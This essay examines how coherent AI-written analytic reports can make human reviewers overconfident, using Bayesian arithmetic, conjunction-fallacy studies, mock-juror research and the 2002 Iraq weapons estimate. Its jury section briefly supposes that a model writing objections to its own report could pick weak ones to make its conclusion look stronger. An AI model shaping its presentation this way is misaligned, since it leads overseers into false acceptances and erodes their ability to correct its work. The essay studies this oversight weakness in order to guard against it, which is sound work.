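# Narrative coherence in AI-written analytic reports and its effect on human overseers

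## When a consistent story is evidence and when it is not

In an analytic report, such as an intelligence estimate, audit opinion or police dossier, an author gathers evidence on a question and argues for a conclusion, for someone else to act on. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write many of these reports, and people still read them. A reviewer is a person who judges whether a report or recommendation is right, and an overseer is a reviewer with the authority to accept, reject or correct the work. Reviewers have long taken coherence as a good sign. But a language model can write a coherent account for almost any conclusion, so its readers may end up more confident than the accuracy of its reports warrants.

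Suppose a city council asks a model whether the local bus operator will go bankrupt within a year. The council knows that passenger numbers have fallen by 12%, a large loan is due in March and the finance director has just resigned. On one run, the model writes that lost fares have drained the operator's cash, that it cannot repay the loan and that the director left ahead of the collapse. On another run, it writes that the operator dropped its loss-making routes and now carries fewer people at a profit, that the bank has renewed the same loan twice before and that the director had reached retirement age. Each report explains all the facts without contradicting itself. They cannot both be right, and a councillor who has only the reports cannot tell which is wrong.

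Coherence is the degree to which a report's claims fit together into one consistent, causally connected account. Fluency is how easy the text is to read and take in, whatever it says. Accuracy is whether the claims and conclusion are true, which has to be checked against something outside the report, such as the operator's books. A report can easily have one of these without the others. Suppose each bus report makes ten claims, none of which contradict each other, and an auditor finds nine true in the bankruptcy report and six in the survival report. The bankruptcy report is then more accurate, though the two are equally coherent. Cutting the average sentence from 35 words to 18 would make both more fluent without changing how many of their claims are true. Even a report with nine true claims out of ten can reach a false conclusion, because the conclusion may depend on the false one, such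 as the claim that the bank will refuse to renew the loan.

A reader's confidence can be described by its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of reports that prove right. If 70 of 100 reports are right, a reviewer who states 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't help distinguish right reports from wrong ones. Discrimination is the ability to give right reports higher confidence than wrong ones. A reviewer who gives 90% to each of the 70 right reports and 80% to each of the 30 wrong ones discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since none of the reports rated 80% is right, and an overseer who accepts anything rated above 75% would accept all 30 wrong ones.

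Each of those thirty approvals is a false acceptance, meaning that a reviewer approved a wrong output. A productive override occurs when a reviewer rejects an AI recommendation that is wrong. False acceptances can have causes other than coherence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Either could lead a reviewer to approve a bad report that is barely coherent, so an experiment on coherence has to separate their effects from the effect of coherence.

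### How far coherence should move a reader

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how much a reader should make of the fact that a report is coherent:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(coherent | right) / P(coherent | wrong)

Odds are the probability that the conclusion is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the vertical bar means "given that it is". The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often right conclusions come in coherent reports with how often wrong ones do.

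Suppose a human analyst is right 70% of the time, so the prior odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The analyst's reports are coherent in 80% of cases when the conclusion is right, but in only 40% when it is wrong, because some facts don't fit. The likelihood ratio for a coherent report is 0.8/0.4 = 2, which doubles the odds to 4.67 and should raise the reader's confidence from 70% to about 82%. Now suppose a model with the same 70% record writes the reports, and they are coherent in 98% of cases when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. The ratio is 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, so the odds rise only to 2.41 and confidence should be about 71%. A reader who learned from human reports how much to trust coherence, and is still 82% confident, is overconfident by between 11 and 12 points.

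On the same figures, an overseer who accepts every coherent report would accept 40% of the human analyst's wrong reports and 95% of the model's. Incoherence is still of some use as a warning, because it should lower the overseer's confidence in a report to 44% for the analyst and 48% for the model. But the overseer would rarely get this warning from the model, because fewer than 3% of its reports would be incoherent, compared with about a third of the analyst's.

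These conclusions depend on the gap between the two probabilities. If a model's wrong reports were inconsistent as often as the analyst's, the model would deserve the same credit as the analyst. Training on human approval, which rewards text that people rate highly, might narrow the gap further. The arithmetic also doesn't establish that real readers become more confident when evidence is presented as a story. Experiments with mock jurors provide more direct evidence on that question.

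### Why detail persuades

The bankruptcy report becomes more convincing if the model adds that the finance director resigned *because* the accounts showed the collapse coming. This connects two separate facts, but the connection may be false. By the conjunction rule of probability, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A), because A is true whenever A and B are both true. If a long report makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Claims in a real report usually depend on one another, in which case that probability can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, but never higher than the probability of the least likely claim.

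In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people's judgments respect the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of the students, which violates the rule. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, meaning that people judge how well a description matches a type and use that as their estimate of probability.

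Other problems in the series come closer to what an analyst does, because the added detail supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a Mr. F. had come up at random in a health survey. Of the students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29%. The separate probabilities had not changed, so the causal link between age and heart attacks must have produced much of the error. Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students read about a convicted smuggler under police investigation and ranked what the police might find. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above drug addiction, but 50% did when the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police.

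Expertise did little to stop people from judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Among 103 practising internists, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, one group of professionals estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their geometric mean estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. Their estimate was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the added condition could only make the outcome less likely. No forecaster saw both versions, and a reviewer normally also sees only one finished account, with no less detailed version to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman applied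 this to lawyers, who may make a case more persuasive by adding a guessed motive, even though each such guess can only lower the case's probability.

They also cautioned that they had built the problems to elicit errors, so the rates do not show how common the error is in ordinary life. The error rate also depended heavily on wording. When they asked for percentages in a version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of students gave the conjunction the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made the same error, and the rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

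That sensitivity to wording is at the centre of a long dispute. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that most participants had taken "probable" in an everyday sense, such as "plausible" or "making a credible story", and so were not reasoning badly. They gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked each to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule, and only 7 of the group's 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Another 20 students estimated frequencies instead. None of them broke the rule, and all but one of their 55 paraphrases of "frequency" were about numbers.

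Misreading does not explain all of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians how they had understood the question, and 60 said they took a listed symptom to be one of several the patient might have. In a betting game whose question did not use the word "probability", students considered a die with four green faces and two red. Of those who played for real money, 65% bet on the sequence green-red-green-red-red-red over the shorter red-green-red-red-red contained in it. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, describe an even simpler test by Fisk and Slattery. A single player has two blue chips out of ten and wins by drawing blue. On a two-person team, one member has two blue chips out of ten and the other has eight, and both must draw blue to win. The single player's chance is 20% and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, yet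 29% of adults picked the team.

Asking for frequencies does not always remove the bias either. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated, with 1,032 online participants, a study that Hertwig and Kahneman had designed together to settle their disagreement. Each participant saw only one version. For 100 people like Linda, the average estimates were 10 bank tellers and 19 bank tellers and feminists. Changing "and" to the less ambiguous "and are" left the second figure at about 20. The effect depends on the material, however, and did not appear with a companion sketch of James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists, for whom the estimates were 18 Republicans and 15 Republicans and artists. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students had estimated every category side by side, which makes it easier to notice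 that one contains another, and this may be why their results differ.

The evidence that thinking aloud reduces errors is mixed. In a study of 76 adults by Marshall and Meins, it reduced errors about people's characters but not about poker chips. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that thinking aloud on its own hardly changed the answers to the Linda problem (82% errors with it, 88% without).

The dispute over what "probable" means matters more for the theory of rationality than for someone who relies on a reviewer. Even if Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, and a reviewer who gives a report "90%" may be grading how good a story it is, an overseer who reads that number as the chance that the report is right will still accept too much. A larger limit on the evidence is that all these problems are a few lines long, while a thirty-page report gives its reader both more to check and more to be persuaded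 by.

### Why witnesses differ from sentences

Testimony gives people a sound reason to trust consistent stories. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) gives a typical example. One doubtful witness puts John at the scene of a robbery, another says that he has a gun, and a third says that he moved a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. No single report would be convincing, but together they make a strong case. C. I. Lewis gave the classic explanation in 1946, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. A false witness has a very large number of stories to choose from, so several who had not conferred would hardly ever choose the same one.

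Suppose the prior chance that John did it is 10%, and each witness is three times as likely to name him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. One such statement raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/9, a probability of 25%. A second independent statement raises it to 50%, a third to 75% and a fourth to 90%. If the last three witnesses instead copied the first, they would have named John whether he was guilty or not, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 25%, however many of them there are.

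In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann set out when coherence should raise confidence, using a model of independent sources already present in earlier work. The sources must be independent and partly reliable. In their murder story, one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit among these reports is little evidence if the sources conferred beforehand, or if all of them saw only the jacket and two guessed the knife and the affair from it. Formally, once we know whether a fact holds, the chance that a source reports it must not depend on the other facts or the other reports.

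Bovens and Hartmann write *p* for the chance that a source reports a fact that holds and *q* for the chance that it reports one that does not, with *p* greater than *q* and *q* greater than zero. Let *x* be *q/p*, and let *a*ₖ be the prior probability that exactly *k* of the *n* claims are false. After all *n* reports have come in, the probability that every claim is true is

*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ)

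If the sources answer at random, *x* is 1, the denominator is 1 and the result is just the prior *a*₀, so coherence makes no difference. If the sources never report a falsehood, *x* is 0 and the story is certain however coherent it is. Coherence affects the result between these extremes. Take three claims with a 5% prior chance of all being true, and sources with *x* = 0.5. If all three claims are false in the remaining 95% of cases, the reports raise the 5% to 30%. If instead there is a 45% chance that exactly one claim is false, a 45% chance that exactly two are and a 5% chance that all three are, the same reports raise it only to 13%.

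Independent witnesses must therefore also be somewhat reliable for their agreement to count as evidence. In 1985, the philosopher Laurence BonJour held that agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility even if no single witness had any. Olsson later proved that it cannot under the usual condition of independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Even with good witnesses, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable. Bovens and Hartmann proved this, and Olsson (2005) reached a similar result by another route in *Against Coherence*. Bovens and Hartmann used pairs of stories in which the more probable story depends on how reliable the witnesses are. The invented pair below is an example, and both of its stories have the same prior chance of being wholly true.

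| | No claim false | One false | Two false | Three false | Wholly true after reports, weak witnesses (*x* = 0.8) | Wholly true after reports, strong witnesses (*x* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 7.9% | 61% |
| Story 2 | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 7.3% | 65% |

A measure based only on how the claims fit together must rank the stories in one fixed order or as tied, and at some level of reliability that ranking is wrong.

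Philosophers have disputed how much this proves. Huemer (2006), in *Against Coherence*, a review that shares its title with Olsson's book, points out that Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence does track truth if the probability of each individual claim is held fixed, which Olsson's version of "other things being equal" does not allow. Huemer also questions the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. One witness repeating an improbable story adds almost nothing to its credibility, while several witnesses each telling it add much more, even though the sentences are the same. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that on most of the proposed measures, more coherence usually goes with higher probability. Despite the proofs, coherence still works as a rule of thumb when the witnesses are separate and fairly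 honest.

A report by a single author does not meet the rule of thumb's conditions. Olsson notes that a well-made novel may be more coherent than reality and is usually not true. Its sentences agree because one person wrote them to agree. Similarly, a language model produces each word based on the text before it, so a claim on page nine fits the claim on page two whether or not either is true. The material the model cites can count as separate testimony, provided that the citations are accurate and the model did not ignore sources that disagreed. In the bus case, the council would learn more from the bank's letter about the loan than from another ten pages of either report.

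## Mock jurors who heard the evidence as a story

The council in the bus example received finished accounts, but jurors in a criminal trial have to put one together themselves. They may listen for days to witnesses who each saw part of what happened and who testify out of chronological order, and often nobody can say what the defendant intended. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, the psychologists Pennington and Hastie (1987) proposed that jurors cope by turning the evidence into a story and basing their verdict on that story rather than on the evidence as they heard it. They tested this "story model" on mock jurors, volunteers who judge a simulated case. Researchers can give two groups of mock jurors the same evidence and change only how it is told, which separates the effect of a good story from the effect of good evidence.

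### How a story becomes a verdict

The model has three stages. First, the juror arranges the evidence into a story of causes and intentions, filling gaps from general knowledge. People expect a story to include an event that starts it, a goal, an action and its consequences, so a juror who hears about a quarrel and then a stabbing will look for a motive and may infer one that no witness mentioned. Next, the juror learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions. Each verdict is a list of requirements about who did what, in what circumstances and in what state of mind. Finally, the juror picks the verdict that best matches the story. A plea of self-defence, for example, requires that the defendant was "unable to escape", so the juror may have to decide whether a man "pinned against a wall" meets that requirement. If the story does not meet a verdict's requirements beyond a reasonable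 doubt, the juror should acquit.

The story can also change how jurors understand the law. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington describe jurors who had to apply the rule that a person claiming self-defence must first "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Many misunderstood the rule. They imagined what the defendant could have done before the fatal fight and concluded that he had lost his right to claim self-defence because he should never have gone there.

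A juror may construct more than one story but usually settles on one. The model has three criteria for accepting a story. *Coverage* is how much of the evidence the story explains. *Coherence* combines consistency (the story does not contradict itself), plausibility (it resembles events the juror knows of or can imagine) and completeness (no expected part is missing). *Uniqueness* means that no rival story is also coherent. Jurors should be most confident when a story does well on all three and fits a verdict closely. Coherence in this sense is broader than the fit among a report's claims, because plausibility depends on what the juror already believes.

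Both bus reports would do well on these tests, and a councillor who received only one of them would probably also find its story unique. Hastie and Pennington say jurors are swayed by a story's consistency and plausibility, and give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of each step from evidence to conclusion. A reviewer most needs to check those last two things.

*The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) reviews early studies of the model, in which mock jurors who reached different verdicts told different stories about the same evidence. In a memory test, jurors were also more likely to "recognise" sentences from the story that matched their own verdict. Pennington and Hastie report that this included sentences that had never been part of the evidence. But the jurors could have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify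 it. To show that stories cause verdicts, an experiment had to change the story while keeping the evidence the same.

### The same evidence in two orders

Pennington and Hastie tested mock jurors with evidence from a real murder trial, *Commonwealth v. Johnson*, in a study published in full in 1988. The defendant had killed a man in a fight and said it was self-defence. The researchers reduced the trial to 100 sentences, 50 for each side, and played a recording of them to 130 college students, who then chose between murder and not guilty. Each side's sentences came either in story order, the order in which the events happened, or in witness order, the order of testimony at the original trial. The prosecution always went first. The table gives the share of students who chose "guilty".

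| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Putting the prosecution's sentences in story order raised the conviction rate by 15 or 28 percentage points, depending on how the defence evidence was arranged. Doing the same for the defence lowered it by 19 or 32 points. With about 32 students in each group, each group's conviction rate could be off by about 15 points either way, but the gap between the lowest rate, 31%, and the highest, 78%, is too large to be chance. The students also rated a side's case as stronger when they heard it in story order, though the rating also depended on how the other side's evidence was arranged.

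The experiment had no independent record of whether Johnson had acted in self-defence, so it could not show which students were right. It does show that the order of evidence can lead people into error. Story order helped whichever side had it, so it did not indicate which side was right. In one cell 78% of students found Johnson guilty of murder, compared with 31% in another, so most students in one of the two cells were wrong whether or not he was guilty.

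Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdict, whichever it was, than those who heard only one side or neither in that order. Two well-told rival stories should have made them less sure, because neither was unique. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted the result, but they took it as further evidence that the strength of the alternative story matters. A simpler explanation is that people become surer of their conclusion when the evidence is easy to follow. If so, good organisation alone could make a reviewer more confident in a report.

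In 1992 the same two researchers published three more experiments. In the first, making a story easier or harder to construct again changed the verdicts, and it also changed the effect of information about a witness's credibility. People remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so story order did not change verdicts simply by improving their memory.

The other two experiments varied how people gave their judgments. Some made a single judgment at the end of the case, and their answers followed the story model better than they followed Bayes' theorem or a model of gradual adjustment. Others gave a rating after each block of evidence, and a gradual-adjustment model described their answers. In a simple model of that kind,

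new rating = old rating + *w* × (what the latest item suggests − old rating)

where *w* is the weight given to the latest item. A juror who is 50% sure of guilt, hears an item that suggests 90% and gives it a weight of 0.25 moves to 60%. People who work this way don't need a story to reach a judgment. This suggests that an overseer who asks for a rating of each claim may get a different judgment from one who asks for a verdict on the whole report. Whether it would be a more accurate one is another matter, since adding up ratings in this way can go wrong too, for instance by giving too much weight to whatever comes last.

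### How a verdict changes the evidence

In the story model, evidence shapes the story and the story determines the verdict. Later work found that the verdict people are leaning towards also affects how they see the evidence, making the evidence for it seem stronger and the evidence against it seem weaker. Psychologists call this change a coherence shift, and the process behind it coherence-based reasoning. One explanation treats a person's beliefs about a case as a network, with positive links between claims that support each other and negative links between claims that conflict. Confidence in each claim raises or lowers confidence in the claims linked to it until the network settles, usually with high confidence in one set of claims and low confidence in the rival set. The verdict is part of the network, so it and the evidence affect each other.

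In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) measured these shifts with an invented lawsuit. A software company sues an investor for posting a negative message about it online shortly before its share price collapsed. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Students first rated similar questions in unrelated settings, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, rated the arguments in it, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again.

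Of the 47 students analysed in the first experiment, 49% decided for Quest and 51% for Smith. The average ratings of these two groups were 0.8 points apart before they read the case, 2.23 points apart after they read it but before they gave a verdict, and 2.55 points apart after the verdict. The ratings also became more correlated. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, 2 were significantly positive at the start and 16 were after reading. A student who favoured Quest had come to think that Quest was right about the message, the motive and the nature of the internet, though these have little to do with one another. A control group of 25 who answered the opening questions twice without seeing the case showed no such change.

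The shifts were about as large when students were not making a decision. In a second experiment, 125 students read the case believing they only had to memorise it, and in a third, some of the 166 students expected to explain it to someone else or to receive more information later. A reviewer who reads a report just to understand it may therefore begin to interpret its evidence in light of one conclusion before starting to assess it. The case was three single-spaced pages long and students spent 20 to 30 minutes on it, so the task was closer to reading a report than the Linda problem is.

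In an earlier study, summarised by Simon and colleagues, Holyoak and Simon made one of the case's 12 arguments more favourable to one side. More people then decided for that side, and their ratings of the other arguments also shifted towards it, even when those arguments were unrelated to the changed one. After deciding, people had trouble recalling their initial ratings. If reports have the same effect, a reviewer who accepts one persuasive error may rate the sound and unsound claims around it more highly, and may not notice the change.

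Confidence was high for such a balanced case. In the third experiment, 58% decided for Quest and 42% for Smith, and 91% rated their confidence at 3 or more out of 5. If the case has a right answer, at most 58% of the students chose it, so at least 33% were both wrong and at least moderately confident. This doesn't prove that they were overconfident, because a rating of 3 out of 5 is not a probability, and part of the dispute is about what the law should be, which no fact can settle.

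The same evidence can strengthen opposite stories. *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* describes a test with ECHO, a computer program that works out which of several connected claims to accept. ECHO produced the same verdicts as mock jurors when it was given the stories they had told. Two of the jurors had reached very different verdicts, yet both of their stories became more coherent when the researchers linked them to the trial testimony, which was inconsistent.

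Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that this process inflates support for the chosen decision, and that courts make systematic errors because they overlook it. However, Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, note that the shifts disappear after some time. An overseer might therefore do better to wait between reading a report and approving it, although waiting would not help anyone remember what the report left out.

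### When the numbers changed and the story did not

If jurors judge a case by its story, they may pay little attention to how strong each piece of evidence is. *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (Glöckner and Engel, 2013) tested this by changing the probabilities stated in a case while keeping its facts the same. The case concerned an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) describes a version of the case in which few people knew the code to the safe, a witness was highly confident of having seen the accused there, and someone had seen a car of the type he drove, which was rare locally. In his favour, someone else had seen him soon afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in the time.

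An example shows how much such numbers should matter. Suppose four people, including the accused, knew the code and each was equally likely to be the thief, so the odds that the accused did it are 1 to 3. The thief drove the same type of car as the accused. If one driver in a hundred has that type of car, this evidence multiplies the odds by 100, raising the probability of guilt to 97%. If one driver in five has one, it multiplies the odds by 5, raising the probability to about 63%. The story is the same in both cases, but only the first probability comes near what most people would call proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

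Glöckner and Engel found that even massive changes in the stated probabilities did not affect the conviction rate or people's estimates of how probable a conviction was. They suggest that people have little to compare such numbers with. Mock jurors may know that eyewitnesses are unreliable and still treat a witness who is 80% sure much like one who is 99% sure. Analytic reports often express the strength of evidence in numbers or in words such as "likely", and a reader may similarly take in the account of what happened but overlook the stated confidence in it.

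Mock jurors told to convict only if guilt was proven "beyond a reasonable doubt" convicted less often than those told to use a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that guilt is more likely than not. The stricter standard should have this effect, and coherence shifts did not cancel it. An overseer may thus be able to make reviewers more cautious by asking for stronger proof. But an earlier paper on this research, *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (Engel and Glöckner, 2008), reports that when people had to name the lowest probability of guilt that would justify a conviction, their answers for the two standards were too close together. It also reports fewer convictions under both standards than the probabilities implied. These mock jurors were too cautious, so people who ignore the strength of evidence do not necessarily accept too much.

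The order of the evidence also mattered in the safe case. In two studies with 221 and 332 participants, Engel and colleagues found that the evidence people heard last influenced them most, whether or not they had been asked halfway through which way they leaned. Order cannot explain the differences in the Johnson experiment, because the prosecution always spoke first. But it gives a report writer another way to influence readers without changing any facts.

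### People who knew they had heard one side

Jurors hear two sides, but someone reading a report usually hears from one author who argues for one conclusion. The reader may know this and try to allow for it. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested how well people make that adjustment. Theirs are among the few mock-juror experiments in which researchers could check the answers.

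In the first experiment, 137 students read the background facts of six legal disputes. Some also read the arguments of both sides, while the rest read those of one side or neither. The arguments added no facts and were easy to predict from the background. Everyone then estimated how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff, the person bringing the case. The instructions reminded students who hadn't read both sides that the jurors had seen more than they had. Everyone also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number, so a narrower range meant more confidence.

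Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments expected 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who had read only the defendant's expected 9.5. Students who had read both expected 11.3. Students who had read only one side should have been less sure, but they gave slightly narrower ranges, 10.4 votes wide on average compared with 11.1, and were no more accurate. Estimates based on the plaintiff's arguments missed the actual share of votes by an average of 22 percentage points. Estimates based on the defendant's arguments missed by 18 points, the same as estimates based on both sides, so reading only one side did not always reduce accuracy.

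In a more lifelike version with a similar result, 203 students watched actors playing lawyers argue for nearly four minutes each. Those who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes, and those who saw only the defendant's predicted 7.7. Students who saw only one side again gave narrower ranges (7.9 votes against 8.6). Their average error was slightly larger (24 points against 22), but that difference could have been due to chance.

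Hearing one side therefore changed people's predictions a good deal and their confidence only a little, by less than one vote in 20. But their confidence rose when it should have fallen. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the coherence of what people had read, since one side's arguments agree with each other but conflict with the other side's. The bias was greatest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is when a council or a minister is most likely to ask for a report. However, the researchers tested how well people predicted other students' votes, not whether they knew who deserved to win.

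Asking people to consider the side they hadn't read removed much of the bias. In the last experiment, 149 students each read one side of two disputes. Before predicting the votes, half of them had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Depending on which side students had read, the average prediction differed by 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 votes with it. Students who were asked the question rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, which suggests that the others had mostly overlooked the opposing case rather than dismissed it. Two other methods address the same concern: analysis of competing hypotheses, in which intelligence analysts weigh evidence against several explanations, and debate between AI models. Brenner and colleagues reported how the question changed people's predictions, but not whether it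 changed their confidence or accuracy.

People can also make a balanced case one-sided for themselves. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* found that some mock jurors built a single story from selected evidence and ignored whatever did not fit, while others compared several stories with the evidence. Those with a single story chose more extreme verdicts and were very certain of them. *Evidence coverage and argument skills* (2004) found that the jurors who were most certain of their verdict had not used the most evidence. People who quickly feel certain may stop looking for other stories, so neither result shows that having a single story causes certainty. For an overseer, a reviewer's certainty is still a poor sign of how thoroughly the reviewer has gone through the evidence.

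### When someone else supplies the story

In most of these experiments, people had to build the story themselves. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes this as demanding work that requires many inferences. When 20 students thought aloud about a civil case, 15 relied mainly on a story they had put together, and only one considered every legal requirement in the judge's instructions. A report saves its reader this work. That could make its story more persuasive, because the reader has less reason to think of another one, or less persuasive, because people may be less committed to an account they did not work out for themselves.

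The Open University's *Jury decision making* points out that jurors may adopt the prosecution's or the defence's story instead of inventing their own. In an unpublished experiment that Hastie mentions in his 1999 review, mock jurors heard a lawyer outline one of the two stories in an opening statement. Of those who heard the prosecution's story, 75% convicted, compared with 40% of those who heard the defence's. Of the jury experiments, this one comes closest to the situation of someone reading a report. However, it was small, as the reported test statistic fits two groups of about 20 people each. There is also no mention of a group that heard neither story, so the result does not show how much a supplied story adds to one that jurors build themselves.

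A short section on objections could make a report's conclusion look stronger if the objections are weak. In his later review, Hastie cites experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story at all. In his own laboratory, conviction rates were 48–54% with a weak defence story and 42–45% without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who hear a weak defence may assume that nothing better is available, whereas people who hear none can still imagine a good one. A model that writes both a report and the objections to it could choose weak objections.

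Most mock jurors in these studies were students who had no stake in the outcome and could not look anything up. A professional reviewer can ask for the source of a claim and may know how often such claims turn out to be wrong. Hastie and Pennington had four trial judges respond to two of their cases. The judges also built stories, but they spent much more time than the jurors on whether witnesses were credible and whether each inference held. They also tended to check the story against earlier cases they remembered. Four judges are too few to show that training protects people from a well-told story, and the study did not establish whether their verdicts were more accurate.

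## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons and the methods meant to prevent another

Unlike mock jurors, intelligence analysts can ask where a claim came from, and later events sometimes show whether they were right. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, a joint assessment for the president and other policymakers. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade, that it had biological weapons and mobile factories for making them, and that it probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found no revived nuclear programme, no biological weapons and no substantial chemical stockpile. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 inquiry ordered by President George W. Bush, concluded that all these assessments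 were wrong. The agencies had correctly judged that some of Iraq's missiles could fly further than the United Nations allowed, but they got almost nothing else right.

### How the agencies reached their conclusion

The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War of 1991, when they badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they learned that it had hidden a large programme and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the agencies had very little information. In December 2000 they still did not think Iraq had taken major steps to restart its nuclear programme.

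The WMD Commission criticized the analysts for letting their suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons again harden into a presumption, though it did not blame them for the suspicion itself. The analysts began to require proof that Iraq had *no* weapons, and some took evidence against their view as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them.

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that they were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for use in a bomb. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for 81-millimetre rockets. The post-war investigators agreed with the specialists. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors about rockets that used tubes of the same alloy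 and identical dimensions.

The CIA became more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges after the army's experts on conventional weapons told it that they were very unlikely to be for rockets. But the army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged what the tubes were for.

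Analysts also made ambiguous details fit the theory. They considered a price of up to $17.50 a tube high and took it as a sign that the purchase was important, though an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube made to looser tolerances. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said so whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, so the statement's likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it should hardly have changed anyone's mind. If a denial made centrifuges more probable, an admission would have had to make them less probable, because the probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, must average to the probability beforehand.

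The judgment about biological weapons rested on much less evidence. In earlier estimates the agencies had said that Iraq could have such weapons, but in October 2002 they said with "high confidence" that it had them. They changed their judgment largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service about mobile factories for biological agents and turned out to have made the story up. Although the foreign service did not let American officers question him, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said between January 2000 and September 2001.

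The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts relied too heavily on Curveball because his story agreed with what they already believed. It also noted that frequent reports on one topic, such as those in the president's daily briefing, seem to confirm each other even when they all come from the same source. A hundred reports of one man's account are little better as evidence than a single report, unless they contain details that someone can check.

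The agencies inferred almost entirely from Curveball's account that the mobile factories existed, and then inferred largely from the factories that Iraq had biological weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which published its own inquiry in July 2004, called this "layering", meaning that analysts based an assessment on an earlier one without carrying forward its uncertainty.

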